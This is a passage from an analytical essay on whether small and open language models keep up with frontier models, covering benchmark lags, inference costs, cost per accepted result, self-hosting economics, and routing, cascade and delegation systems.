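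The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released in April. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, the model was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests, it was eight months behind.

The difference varies by test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics competition, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 92%. On a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not have chosen them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

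A comparison across 17 benchmarks showed the same pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since. However, private tests can overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use an outside company to host the open model, and a badly configured host can make the model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by running the weights itself.

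CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a shorter lag for a newer model. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. However, it scored only 42% on the private software test, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each. In the first era, of simple scaling, open models took well over a year to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched it after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

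Three eras make a very short trend, and the last halving of the catch-up time depends on which model the count starts from. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests, and by that measure the time fell from 8.5 months to 6. Passing the first model of an era also doesn't mean catching up with the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in this era, so they had released about three newer ones by the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5.

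Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their test scores have limits. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

Lambert doubts that there is any acceleration. In February 2026, Lambert estimated that the gap was holding steady at about six months and expected open models to stay six to nine months behind. An average over many benchmarks can hide a very poor result on one of them, and the leading American labs have a better sense of which abilities matter. Lambert makes an exception for coding, where open developers have plenty of public data and can check answers automatically.

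Lambert is also surprised that the gap isn't wider, given how much more money the leading laboratories have. A possible explanation is that performance rises only slowly as computation increases, which is the mechanism in Gundlach and colleagues' model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, based on a version of the Artificial Analysis scores designed for comparisons over time. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind the closed frontier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship open models were mostly two to six months behind on the day of release, with no steady trend. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

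Raschka's date lets us check an older forecast. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a tongue-in-cheek company blog post from about six months earlier, fitted a line to the shrinking lag of open models on Artificial Analysis' main index and extended it to zero. On the predicted date, the best open model was still three months behind.

### What a constant lag means

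If open models stay the same number of months behind, whether the gap closes depends on how it is measured. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open models are about 4.4 months behind on task length, and that the best closed model handles tasks 1.74 times as long. If that lag stayed the same, the ratio would too, but the difference in hours would double every time the frontier did. When the closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the open one can handle tasks of about 7 hours, and when the closed model reached 120 hours, the open one would reach about 69. On a test with a maximum score, the same lag would eventually leave no visible difference.

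Mozilla's own trend lines show a shrinking lag rather than a constant one. In them, the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, on the kind of measure where the theory predicts a permanent gap. Doubleword's forecast shows the risk of extending such lines. The trend also does not refute the theory, which assumes a developer with a fixed budget, while the companies behind the best open models are spending more and more.

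Tests of long tasks give some support to the distinction. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short computer security tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and it cannot tell whether the model lacked the security skills or lost track of what it was doing. Both lags were shorter than through most of 2025, when AISI measured six to ten months.

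Epoch AI's later work also puts the lag at six or seven months on particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months for a test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

### What could break the model

The theory assumes that the fixed-budget developer gets the same improvements in algorithms as everyone else, but frontier laboratories could keep their best methods secret. If only enough leaked out to give the other developer a 1.4-fold gain a year instead of 2.8, the gap in loss would peak at 0.40 after four and a half years and still be 0.29 after ten, about three times as large as with the 2.8-fold gain. Fogelson and colleagues point out that measures with a ceiling would still converge in the long run as long as some progress spreads, but that could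 take too long to matter.

Some algorithms also help large training runs more than small ones. Fogelson and colleagues treat this advantage as extra spending by the frontier developer, so in their analysis it delays convergence but doesn't prevent it.

Training by trial and error is a more basic problem, because the scaling law describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues argue that models converge because there are only so many abilities to learn from such text. A model that learns from its own attempts can go beyond it, and they are uncertain whether their conclusions apply there. They are also cautious about contests between models, since a tiny difference in loss can decide which model wins.

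This kind of training also makes distillation less useful, as Lambert notes. Even so, open developers caught up with o1-preview, the first model of the reasoning era, in less than nine months. New training methods seem to open a gap that later closes, and the average lag depends on how often new methods are invented.

AI that speeds up AI research could give the frontier developer faster progress that it doesn't share. This would matter little on a bounded measure such as loss, because the gap can't exceed the fixed-budget developer's own avoidable loss. That avoidable loss is 0.10 after ten years, so even an infinitely fast frontier developer would then lead by 0.10 instead of 0.09. Task length has no such limit, so the lead there could become very large.

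The result would also depend on who can use the AI that does the research. If laboratories sell it, smaller developers can speed up their work too. If they reserve their strongest models for their own staff, as Anthropic does with Model 2, they keep more of the gain themselves.

Growth in frontier spending may also slow, since that spending has to bring in enough revenue to pay for itself. Fogelson and colleagues prove that a measure converges under exponential growth in computation if and only if it converges when computation grows as a power of time, such as t² for one developer and t³ for another. This slower growth would delay convergence on measures with a ceiling. If the frontier developer's spending stopped growing faster than everyone else's, the gap in computation would stop widening.

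A limit on frontier capability, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026, would change the outcome most. If frontier laboratories stopped at some level and other developers did not, every measure of capability, including task length, would in effect have a ceiling. In the worked example, a frontier developer that froze its effective computation after five years would lose its lead a little under five years later. Real open developers are months behind and would probably catch up far sooner. If the limit applied to everyone, open models would reach it and stop too. A limit that rose over time would slow the frontier without stopping it, and other developers would catch up if they improved faster than the limit rose.

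## What a finished task costs on a small and on a large model

Even if small models never quite catch up, people might still choose them to save money. The objection's third premise is that general models are already so cheap that the savings don't matter. That is true for fifty short replies a day, since the bills for Mistral's two models would differ by about $14 a year. For heavier use, whether the savings matter depends on how many tokens a task takes, what each token costs, and how often someone has to throw the result away.

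### What sets the price of a token

For each token, a processor reads the model's weights from memory and does arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, takes the processor's time per token to be whichever of the two is longer:

time per token = max[(p × N) ÷ (b × B), 2N ÷ C].

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and b is the number of users the processor serves at once. B is the memory speed in bytes per second, and C is the number of operations the processor can do per second. The processor reads the weights once for the whole batch, so the reading time per user falls as the batch grows. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter for each user, whatever the batch size.

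Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, can read about 3.3 trillion bytes from memory and do about 990 trillion operations each second. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits takes up 16 GB, so for each token, reading the model takes about 4.8 milliseconds and one user's arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds. With a single user, the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. With about 300 users sharing each read, the two times are equal. If the processor costs $2 an hour to rent, a million tokens cost $2.70 with one user and less than a cent with 300.

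Real services cost far more than that minimum because users want quick answers, and a heavily loaded processor responds slowly. For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, Erdil calculates a cost of about $0.11 per million tokens at full use of the processor and $0.70 in the setup that best balances cost and speed.

Processing input costs less than generating output because the processor can handle all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Erdil expects output to cost about three times as much as input, but the gap in the laboratories' prices is wider. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), the price of output is five times that of input on Anthropic's Opus and six times on OpenAI's Sol and Luna.

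Each new token is more expensive to generate when the text is long, because the processor must also read the cache for all the preceding text. With 100,000 tokens of text, Mistral Large 2 has to read 36 GB of cache for every token it writes. Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. Reading DeepSeek-V3's more compact cache would cost about a sixth as much. An agent that keeps a long history can therefore be expensive to run even on a model that is cheap for short chats.

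The rest of the price is the seller's margin. Erdil found that companies hosting open models charged less than twice what the processors cost to rent. Closed laboratories have more freedom over their prices, though they have not always made money. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024, when its costs were nearly twice its revenue, to about 40% in 2025. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference to earn $6 billion from GPT-5 and the products sold with it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At most 55 cents of each dollar of revenue went on the computing behind its answers, so the company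 has some room to cut prices if cheaper models take its customers.

### Cost per accepted result

Customers want finished work, and a cheap answer is no bargain if it is usually wrong. *Cost-of-Pass* measures this directly. If a model succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, it needs 1/s attempts on average to get one right answer. The expected cost of a right answer is then the cost of an attempt divided by s, and it is infinite for a model that never succeeds. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) counts only the model's own cost, but somebody also has to find out which answers are right. Adding that gives

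cost per accepted result = (model cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate.

Suppose a small model costs one cent per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time, while a large one costs 20 cents and succeeds 95% of the time. (Twenty cents buys 5,000 output tokens from Fable 5.2.) The cheaper choice depends on who does the checking:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost per attempt | $0.01 | $0.20 |
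| Success rate | 70% | 95% |
| Cost per accepted result, with $2 of human checking | $2.87 | $2.32 |
| Cost per accepted result, with half a cent of automatic checking | $0.021 | $0.216 |

When a person checks each answer, the model's price hardly matters, and the large model is the better choice because it wastes less of that person's time. When a program checks the answers, the small model costs a tenth as much, even though it fails six times as often.

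The two models cost the same when

checking cost = (0.70 × 0.20 − 0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.70) ≈ $0.52.

At a wage of $30 an hour, that is about a minute of somebody's time. Software can test code, or confirm that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, for far less, but a lawyer needs more than a minute to review a contract clause.

Falling prices favour the large model. If both models became ten times cheaper, the dividing line would drop to about 5 cents, or six seconds of the same person's time. Almost any amount of human checking would then justify using the large model. The objection is strongest here, and the small model would keep its advantage only on work that a machine can check.

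The formula makes the small model look cheaper than it is, because it treats a second attempt as equally likely to succeed as the first. A model that misreads a certain kind of invoice will probably misread it again. If the small model can't do 30% of the tasks at all, retrying those tasks is useless, and they have to be done another way, perhaps by the large model.

Checks also miss some mistakes. In the extreme case where nobody checks, the small model saves 19 cents per task but makes 25 more mistakes per hundred tasks, so the large model is cheaper once a mistake costs more than $0.19 ÷ 0.25 = $0.76. Misfiling a newsletter costs less than that, but misdirecting a payment costs much more.

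A low price per token can also hide a high price per attempt. Qwen3.8-27B wrote nearly four times as many tokens as the median open model of its size to complete the Intelligence Index, so even at a quarter of that model's price per token it would have saved almost nothing. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) makes the same point about electricity. A longer answer can use less energy per token, because it spreads the request's fixed energy use over more tokens, but still use more energy in total.

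Buyers with large bills seem to care about the difference in cost. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, quotes the founder of an app-building platform, who compares using frontier models for everything to "chartering a jet to cross the street." Open models handled 7% of the tokens sent through the software company Vercel's gateway in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. This shift is good evidence that price matters, though developers who use a gateway can switch models easily and so are more sensitive to price than most customers. It is weak evidence that buyers prefer small models, because many of the open models these developers chose are large. Gillin adds that companies are reserving frontier models for work that needs them.

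### Running one's own model

A private machine costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the cost of a token on it is

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second).

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured how much this matters by running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on an H100 at $6.98 an hour and sending it requests at different rates. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

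| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 |
| 5 | $1.54 |
| 10 | $0.79 |
| 25 | $0.37 |
| 100 | $0.31 |

The model and the machine are the same in every row, but the cost varies 24-fold. The load that gives the lowest cost is impractical for a chatbot, because users typically wait more than two seconds for the first word. Patil used random text and turned off the software that reuses earlier work, so a real service might do somewhat better.

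Even one request a second, or 86,400 a day, is a lot for most organisations. A firm with 1,000 such requests a day would produce 256,000 output tokens and pay $168 for the processor, or about $650 per million tokens. At Erdil's cheaper rental price of $2 an hour, it would still pay nearly $190 per million. Fable 5.2, one of the most expensive models on sale, costs $40 per million.

The firm would do better to run the model on a desktop computer it already owns, where the only extra cost is electricity. If the computer draws 500 watts and generates 50 tokens a second for one user, a million tokens take five and a half hours and 2.8 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $0.56 at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Mistral charges $0.60 for the same number of output tokens from Small 4, so the firm barely saves money even when it doesn't have to buy the machine. A model with few active parameters, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B,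 would generate tokens several times faster and use correspondingly less electricity.

Having few users raises the cost per token far more for large open models than for small ones. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) estimates the cost of running DeepSeek-R1. The smallest practical installation is a server with eight H100s, which costs about $350,000 and serves about sixteen people at a comfortable speed, for about $21 per million tokens. A cluster of 96 processors with thousands of users brings that down to $0.26. The gap is so wide because each of R1's 256 experts processes only one token in 32, so it takes a very large number of users to keep them all busy.

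Yuan and Long argue for a particular chip that would serve small groups more cheaply, so they have a reason to make the usual server look bad. But *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It prices hardware that can run Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, at $240,000 and puts the hardware's capacity at 507 million tokens a month. Over two years, that comes to about $20 per million tokens before electricity. That capacity assumes the machine runs eight hours a day, 22 days a month. Running it around the clock would reduce the cost to about $5.

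The comparison is therefore very different for an organisation that has to keep its data on site than for one that can use a service. The large model's price is low because many users share the hardware, and a private copy loses that advantage. A small model with one user also leaves most of its machine's capacity unused, but the machine may cost a few thousand dollars instead of a few hundred thousand.

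### Cheap closed models as rivals

Most people with modest needs will compare a small open model with the cheapest closed ones, such as OpenAI's Luna or Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. These models run on processors shared by huge numbers of customers, and the buyer has nothing to install. Patil notes that the laboratories also typically halve the price of work that can wait, and charge about a tenth of the usual price for input that a customer sends repeatedly.

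*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compares such services with one RTX 5090 card. It estimates that answering 10 million questions a month, each from documents that the software looks up, would use $290 of electricity on the card. The same work would cost from $1,900 on Gemini Flash-Lite to $15,000 on GPT-5 mini. The electricity figure looks too high for one card, which would use only about 414 kilowatt-hours if it drew its full 575 watts all month. The work might need several cards, but the saving would still be large.

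The result reverses at low volume. At a million tokens a day, the card would take 24 years to pay for itself, and it would be obsolete long before that. At 30 million a day, it would take less than ten months. A million tokens a day is far more than one person is likely to use in conversation, though a few busy coding agents could use that many.

A privately run small model costs less than the cheap closed ones only if it has steady, heavy work. Its owner might still prefer it for other reasons, such as privacy or the ability to keep using one version. People who want a small open model without running their own machine can buy access from a hosting company. They share the processor with other customers, as they would on a closed service, and can take the same model to another host if the price goes up.

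### Why teams give up on open models

Token prices don't include the work of keeping a model running. Mozilla compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them. Both groups complained about cost and compliance about equally often, but those who had stopped were more likely to name operational problems. Only 17% of the developers in the survey said open models performed too badly, and 12% reported no major difficulty.

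SlashData ran the survey with Mozilla, and its *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives the figures behind Mozilla's finding that larger companies do no better with open models. Among professional developers who use closed models, 54% at small businesses have them in production, compared with 73% at large enterprises. For open models, the figures are 53% and 57%. The price of a closed service includes the tools that SlashData says are missing for open models, such as hosting and ways to upgrade.

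Small companies therefore get open models into production almost as often as closed ones, while large companies do much better with closed models. This is a little more encouraging for open models than the overall gap of 12 points. However, the survey covers open models of all sizes, and some respondents probably used a hosting provider. A small model on a single machine should be easier to run than a large one spread over several servers, but the survey didn't test that.

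The staff time needed to maintain a small model can easily cost more than the model saves on tokens. If an engineer who costs $150,000 a year spends a tenth of the time on maintenance, that costs $15,000. The same money would buy 7 billion output tokens from Mistral Large 4, or nearly 20 million a day. A team that needs fewer than that would save money by paying for Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, and using the engineer's time for other work. The calculation changes if the small model runs on a laptop in software that installs and updates itself, because nobody has to maintain it.

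### How fast prices fall

The objection's defenders expect falling prices to make any remaining difference trivial. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell. They calculated the price of a whole test, including the extra text that reasoning models write, from archived token prices and the number of tokens each model used. Their estimate covers only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price.

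| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The estimate for software is so uncertain that the true price may not have fallen at all. This uncertainty matters because the software test is the closest to the work companies spend the most on.

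If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a task that costs 20 cents on a large model today would cost 2 to 4 cents in a year and less than a cent in two. But prices fall partly because smaller models learn to do the same work. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may explain why the price of high scores falls fastest. When they looked only at open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, they found about a threefold yearly improvement, which they attribute to better algorithms. Someone who gets last year's frontier ability at a tenth of the price may well be using a much smaller model. Falling prices therefore don't show that small models are unnecessary, though they can make owning one pointless.

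The price of reaching the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Simple work was already cheap and is getting cheaper slowly, so a company with an enormous amount of it can't count on next year's prices to cut its bill much.

Total spending did not fall in the same way. The average price of running SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same, and running it on some models cost thousands of dollars, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. People who always use the latest model don't keep the savings. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* acknowledges that inference costs come back with every use, but predicts that the burden will ease as the price of each level of ability falls. The burden does ease for any fixed task, but less so for a customer who keeps moving to harder ones.

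### Price rises and scarce memory

In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its prices, which Mozilla counts as the first rise in the list price of an open model. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, gives the new prices per million output tokens:

| Model | Before 16 August | Peak hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $1.32 | $0.66 |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $3.96 | $1.98 |

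Part of the rise came from the end of a discount. Parameter (2026) reports that DeepSeek had cut V4-Pro's price by 75% in the spring, from $3.48. The peak price is only 14% above the original, and the off-peak price is well below it. At its peak price, V4-Pro costs less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Fable 5.

The gap between DeepSeek's peak and off-peak prices is more informative than the size of the price rise. TechNode lists the peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m., Beijing time. An answer takes the same computation at any hour, so DeepSeek is charging extra for scarce computing capacity. The company said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably."

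Because the weights are open, customers could buy the model from other companies. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) lists a version of V4-Flash at $0.18 per million output tokens in late November on OpenRouter, a marketplace where many companies offer models. That is about a seventh of DeepSeek's own peak price. The page comes from an automatic price tracker, and the price had moved between $0.18 and $0.30 three times in ten days, so a business could hardly count on the lower price. Still, the listing shows how hard it is for the developer of an open model to keep its price high when other firms can sell the same model.

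Memory has become scarce too. Yuan and Long report that high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind inside data-centre processors, is sold out into 2026 and 2027. PitchBook identifies this memory as the main limit on the cost of writing tokens. The shortage has also reached ordinary computers. Apple has dropped the 128, 256 and 512 GB versions of the Mac Studio, a desktop popular with people who run models at home, and the largest version now has 96 GB.

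Ninety-six gigabytes is still plenty for a small model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, so Apple's change mainly hurts people who want to run large open models at home. More expensive memory in cheap phones would weaken the case for small models more, because the people who most need a model on their own device often buy those phones. A farmer who already owns a suitable phone would be unaffected until it broke.

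### Why scarcity keeps small models in use

Even if a large model were better than a small one at every task and both ran on the same processors, it might still make sense to use the small one for easy tasks. A processor running the large model on an easy task can't be used for a hard one at the same time. Economists call this comparative advantage. A surgeon who is also the fastest typist in the hospital still leaves the typing to somebody else to have more time for surgery.

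Say that in one hour a processor can finish 100 easy tasks with the large model or 2,000 with the small one. The large model gets 0.1% of them wrong and the small one 3%, nobody checks the answers, and each mistake costs $2. The cost of an easy task then depends on the price of the processor:

| | Processor at $5 an hour | Processor at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Large model: computing + mistakes | 5.0 + 0.2 = 5.2 cents | 100.0 + 0.2 = 100.2 cents |
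| Small model: computing + mistakes | 0.25 + 6.0 = 6.25 cents | 5.0 + 6.0 = 11.0 cents |

When processors cost less than about $6 an hour, the large model is the better choice even for easy work, because its extra computing costs less than the small model's extra mistakes. Above that price the small model is cheaper, and when processors are expensive it costs about a ninth as much as the large one. The columns differ only in what other people would pay to use the processor for something else.

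If there are enough valuable hard tasks, they will push the price of processors above that line. More capable models could themselves raise the price by creating new uses worth paying for. A laboratory with an extraordinary model and too few processors would raise the model's price until customers moved work like sorting email to smaller models. DeepSeek's peak-hour pricing is a mild example of this.

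The argument depends on capacity staying scarce. If companies built processors faster than customers found valuable work for them, the price of capacity would fall and the large model would take over the easy tasks as well. Scarcity also supports small models in general rather than open ones in particular, because OpenAI can run Luna on the same processors as its flagship and make the same saving.

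Small open models have a further advantage only when they run on machines that nobody would otherwise rent out. Someone's phone can't serve a hospital's diagnostic system, so using it to tidy up a message takes no capacity away from anyone. In that sense, hundreds of millions of existing phones and laptops provide computing that the large laboratories can't buy up. New devices do compete with data centres for memory, because memory makers can sell to either.

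## Small models as parts of larger systems

A system that sends easy work to a small model and hard work to a large one needs a way to tell easy work from hard. A router chooses a model in advance, based on the request. A cascade sends every request to the small model first, then sends the ones it fails on to the large model. In delegation, the large model handles the overall task and gives routine steps to small ones. In speculative decoding, the small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them.

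In all four arrangements, a small model makes a general model cheaper or faster to use, so people could want small models even if general ones are better at everything. Whether the small model has to be open is a separate question.

### Choosing a model in advance

A router is usually a small program trained on past requests and records of which models answered each one correctly. It estimates each model's chance of answering a new request correctly, subtracts a penalty for the model's price, and picks the model with the highest score. The simplest routers find the most similar past requests and choose the model that did best on those.

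*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on the same models and questions. The best one matched GPT-5, the strongest single model in the pool, at 31.7% lower cost, or beat its accuracy by 4% when cost was ignored. Several others could not match GPT-5 at any price. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, although it chose from a much larger set of models.

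Better routing methods have not helped much. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks, and the top five differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. The best were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which would know in advance which models would be right. Random variation in the models' answers explains little of that gap, since about 93% of it remained when the researchers had each model answer ten times and took the majority result.

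One explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, which works for ordinary requests but not for those that only a few models can answer. On one benchmark with nine models, requests that at most three models got right made up 14% of the total but about 65% of the gap. Ten times as much training data, together with larger and better-trained routers, raised accuracy by 1.24 points.

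Small models could gain a lot from better routing. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores for the part of LLMRouterBench that uses only models of about 7 billion parameters. The best single model scored 68.0% and the best router 71.9%, while picking the best of the twenty models for each question would have scored 91.6%. Together, the models can answer many more questions than any one of them can, but none of the routers tested could reliably pick the right model.

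In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and added a router to ChatGPT that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the question, the tools needed, and phrases such as "think hard". Fortune (2025) reported that users complained and that OpenAI had to fix faulty routing. A few months later OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its $5 plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These users then got the fastest and cheapest model by default. OpenAI now leaves more of the choice to users. Free users start with Luna and can press a "Think" button for harder questions.

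### Trying the small model first

A cascade does not have to predict anything, because it sees the small model's answer before deciding. Suppose an attempt by the small model costs s, checking it costs v, and the large model costs b. If the small model settles a share p of cases, the average cost is

s + v + (1 − p) × b,

because every case pays for the small model and the check, and the failures also pay for the large model. Sending everything straight to the large model costs b, so trying the small one first saves money if

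p > (s + v) ÷ b.

If the large model costs 20 times as much as the small one and checking is free, the small model has to settle only 5% of cases to break even. If checking costs 30% as much as the large model, it has to settle 35%. The price of the small model then hardly matters, because even a free one would have to settle 30%.

Some wrong answers get past the check. If that happens in an extra share e of all cases, compared with using the large model throughout, and each mistake costs m, the condition becomes

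p > (s + v + e × m) ÷ b.

Suppose the small model costs 1 cent per case, the large one costs 20 cents, checking is free, and 2% of cases end in an uncaught mistake. If each mistake costs $2, the small model has to settle 25% of cases for the cascade to break even. If each costs $10, it would have to settle 105%, so the cascade cannot break even. As with the cost per accepted result, cheap and reliable checking matters more than cheap tokens.

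Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, tested the idea on the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. They used two open models from the same family, GLM-4.7-Flash with 30 billion parameters and GLM-4.7 with 355 billion:

| Time an experienced engineer would need | Share of tasks | Solved by the small model | Solved by the large model |
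|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 62% | 77% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| Over an hour | 9% | 2% | 36% |

The small model solved about 43% of the tasks, but the cascade cut processor time by only 16.4%, because the small model's failed attempts also used processors and it did best on the easy tasks, which took the large model about a third less processor time than the others. A router that knew the difficulty of every task in advance would have saved 17.9%, barely more than trying the small model first. The cascade also roughly doubled the average time per task, from 41.6 minutes to 84.5, which may not matter for work left running overnight but would matter to someone waiting for an answer.

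Zhou and colleagues calculated these savings from recordings of each model working alone. They used the benchmark's own tests to decide which tasks to pass to a larger model, so checking was free and always correct. A software team rarely has a complete set of tests for a bug before fixing it, so its savings would probably be smaller.

Where no test exists, the check can use the small model's own confidence, measured from the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote, which takes almost no extra computation. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades this way from eight models. Two-model cascades scored 2.1 to 8.2 points higher than the best single model on the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve the score in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never raised it by more than 0.43 points.

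Passing a question to a larger model helps only if the small model is wrong and the larger one is right. Low confidence often means that the question is hard for every model, so the cascade runs a larger model that also gets it wrong. Bouchard tested this with simulated confidence scores. When the scores reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model helped on four of five benchmarks. When they also reflected how hard the question was for all the models, the gains did not last.

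A system can also decide partway through a task whether to call a stronger model. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a cheap model works on a bug for a few turns and a router then uses its progress to make that decision. Lu and colleagues suggest the same kind of remedy for the weakness of ordinary routers. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) hands single steps, instead of whole tasks, to a stronger model in agents that operate a computer through its screen. A model with 8 billion parameters worked by default, and Kimi K2.5, a much larger open model, took over when needed. The pair completed 58.2% of tasks at about five cents each, a saving of 61.4%. Using a better large model raised the success rate a lot, while replacing the small model changed it only modestly.

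### Handing routine steps to a small model

In delegation, the large model stays in control throughout. It splits the task, writes instructions for each piece, reads the results and produces the final answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this arrangement suits work such as reorganising a large program, where nobody can list the pieces in advance.

Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, tested it with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in charge and a small open model on a local graphics card doing the searching, reading and testing. They adapted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which already starts helper agents called subagents. On 50 long coding tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE, the results were:

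| Subagents | Instruction on delegating | Tasks solved | Paid to OpenAI per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Sol | No | 29 | $2.11 |
| Copies of Sol | Yes | 34 | $1.27 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 29 | $0.70 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | Yes | 30 | $0.71 |

The instruction told Sol to hand over most of the work that needs many tool calls, because every step adds the cost of rereading the agent's whole history. About three-fifths of the saving came from this instruction and the rest from using a small model. The instruction also prevented failures. Without it, Sol gave the 2-billion-parameter model work that was too hard and solved 22 tasks, seven fewer than it solved alone.

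On 30 of the same tasks, Qwen working alone solved 5 and MiniCPM solved none, so Sol's supervision made even a very weak model useful. With only 50 tasks, a difference of a few tasks is probably chance, so the result is better evidence about cost than about quality. Delegation also took longer, with a median time of 38 minutes compared with 25. Delegation saved the least money on short tasks, and on 11% of the shortest it cost more than having Sol do everything.

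Other tests have had worse results. *MS-Eval* (2026) let eight leading models use subagents for office work involving many tools. Most of the open models did better and worked more efficiently, but the closed ones cost more and did worse. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, nearly five per task, and attributed this to the model's preference because heavy delegation was not associated with better results. Neither result concerns small helpers in particular, but both suggest that a large model can't be relied on to judge when delegation is worthwhile, which may be why Gu and Lin's instruction mattered so much.

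### Drafting tokens for a large model

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and a large model calculates its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass. The large model accepts the tokens up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. The small model then continues drafting from there. This can save time when a processor serves one user, because the large model reads its weights once per pass, and checking five tokens in a pass takes barely longer than writing one.

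In the simplest version, the large model accepts a drafted token only if it would have chosen the same one. Other versions accept each token with a chance that depends on both models' probabilities. Either way, the finished text follows the large model's probabilities exactly, so a weak draft slows generation but doesn't lower quality.

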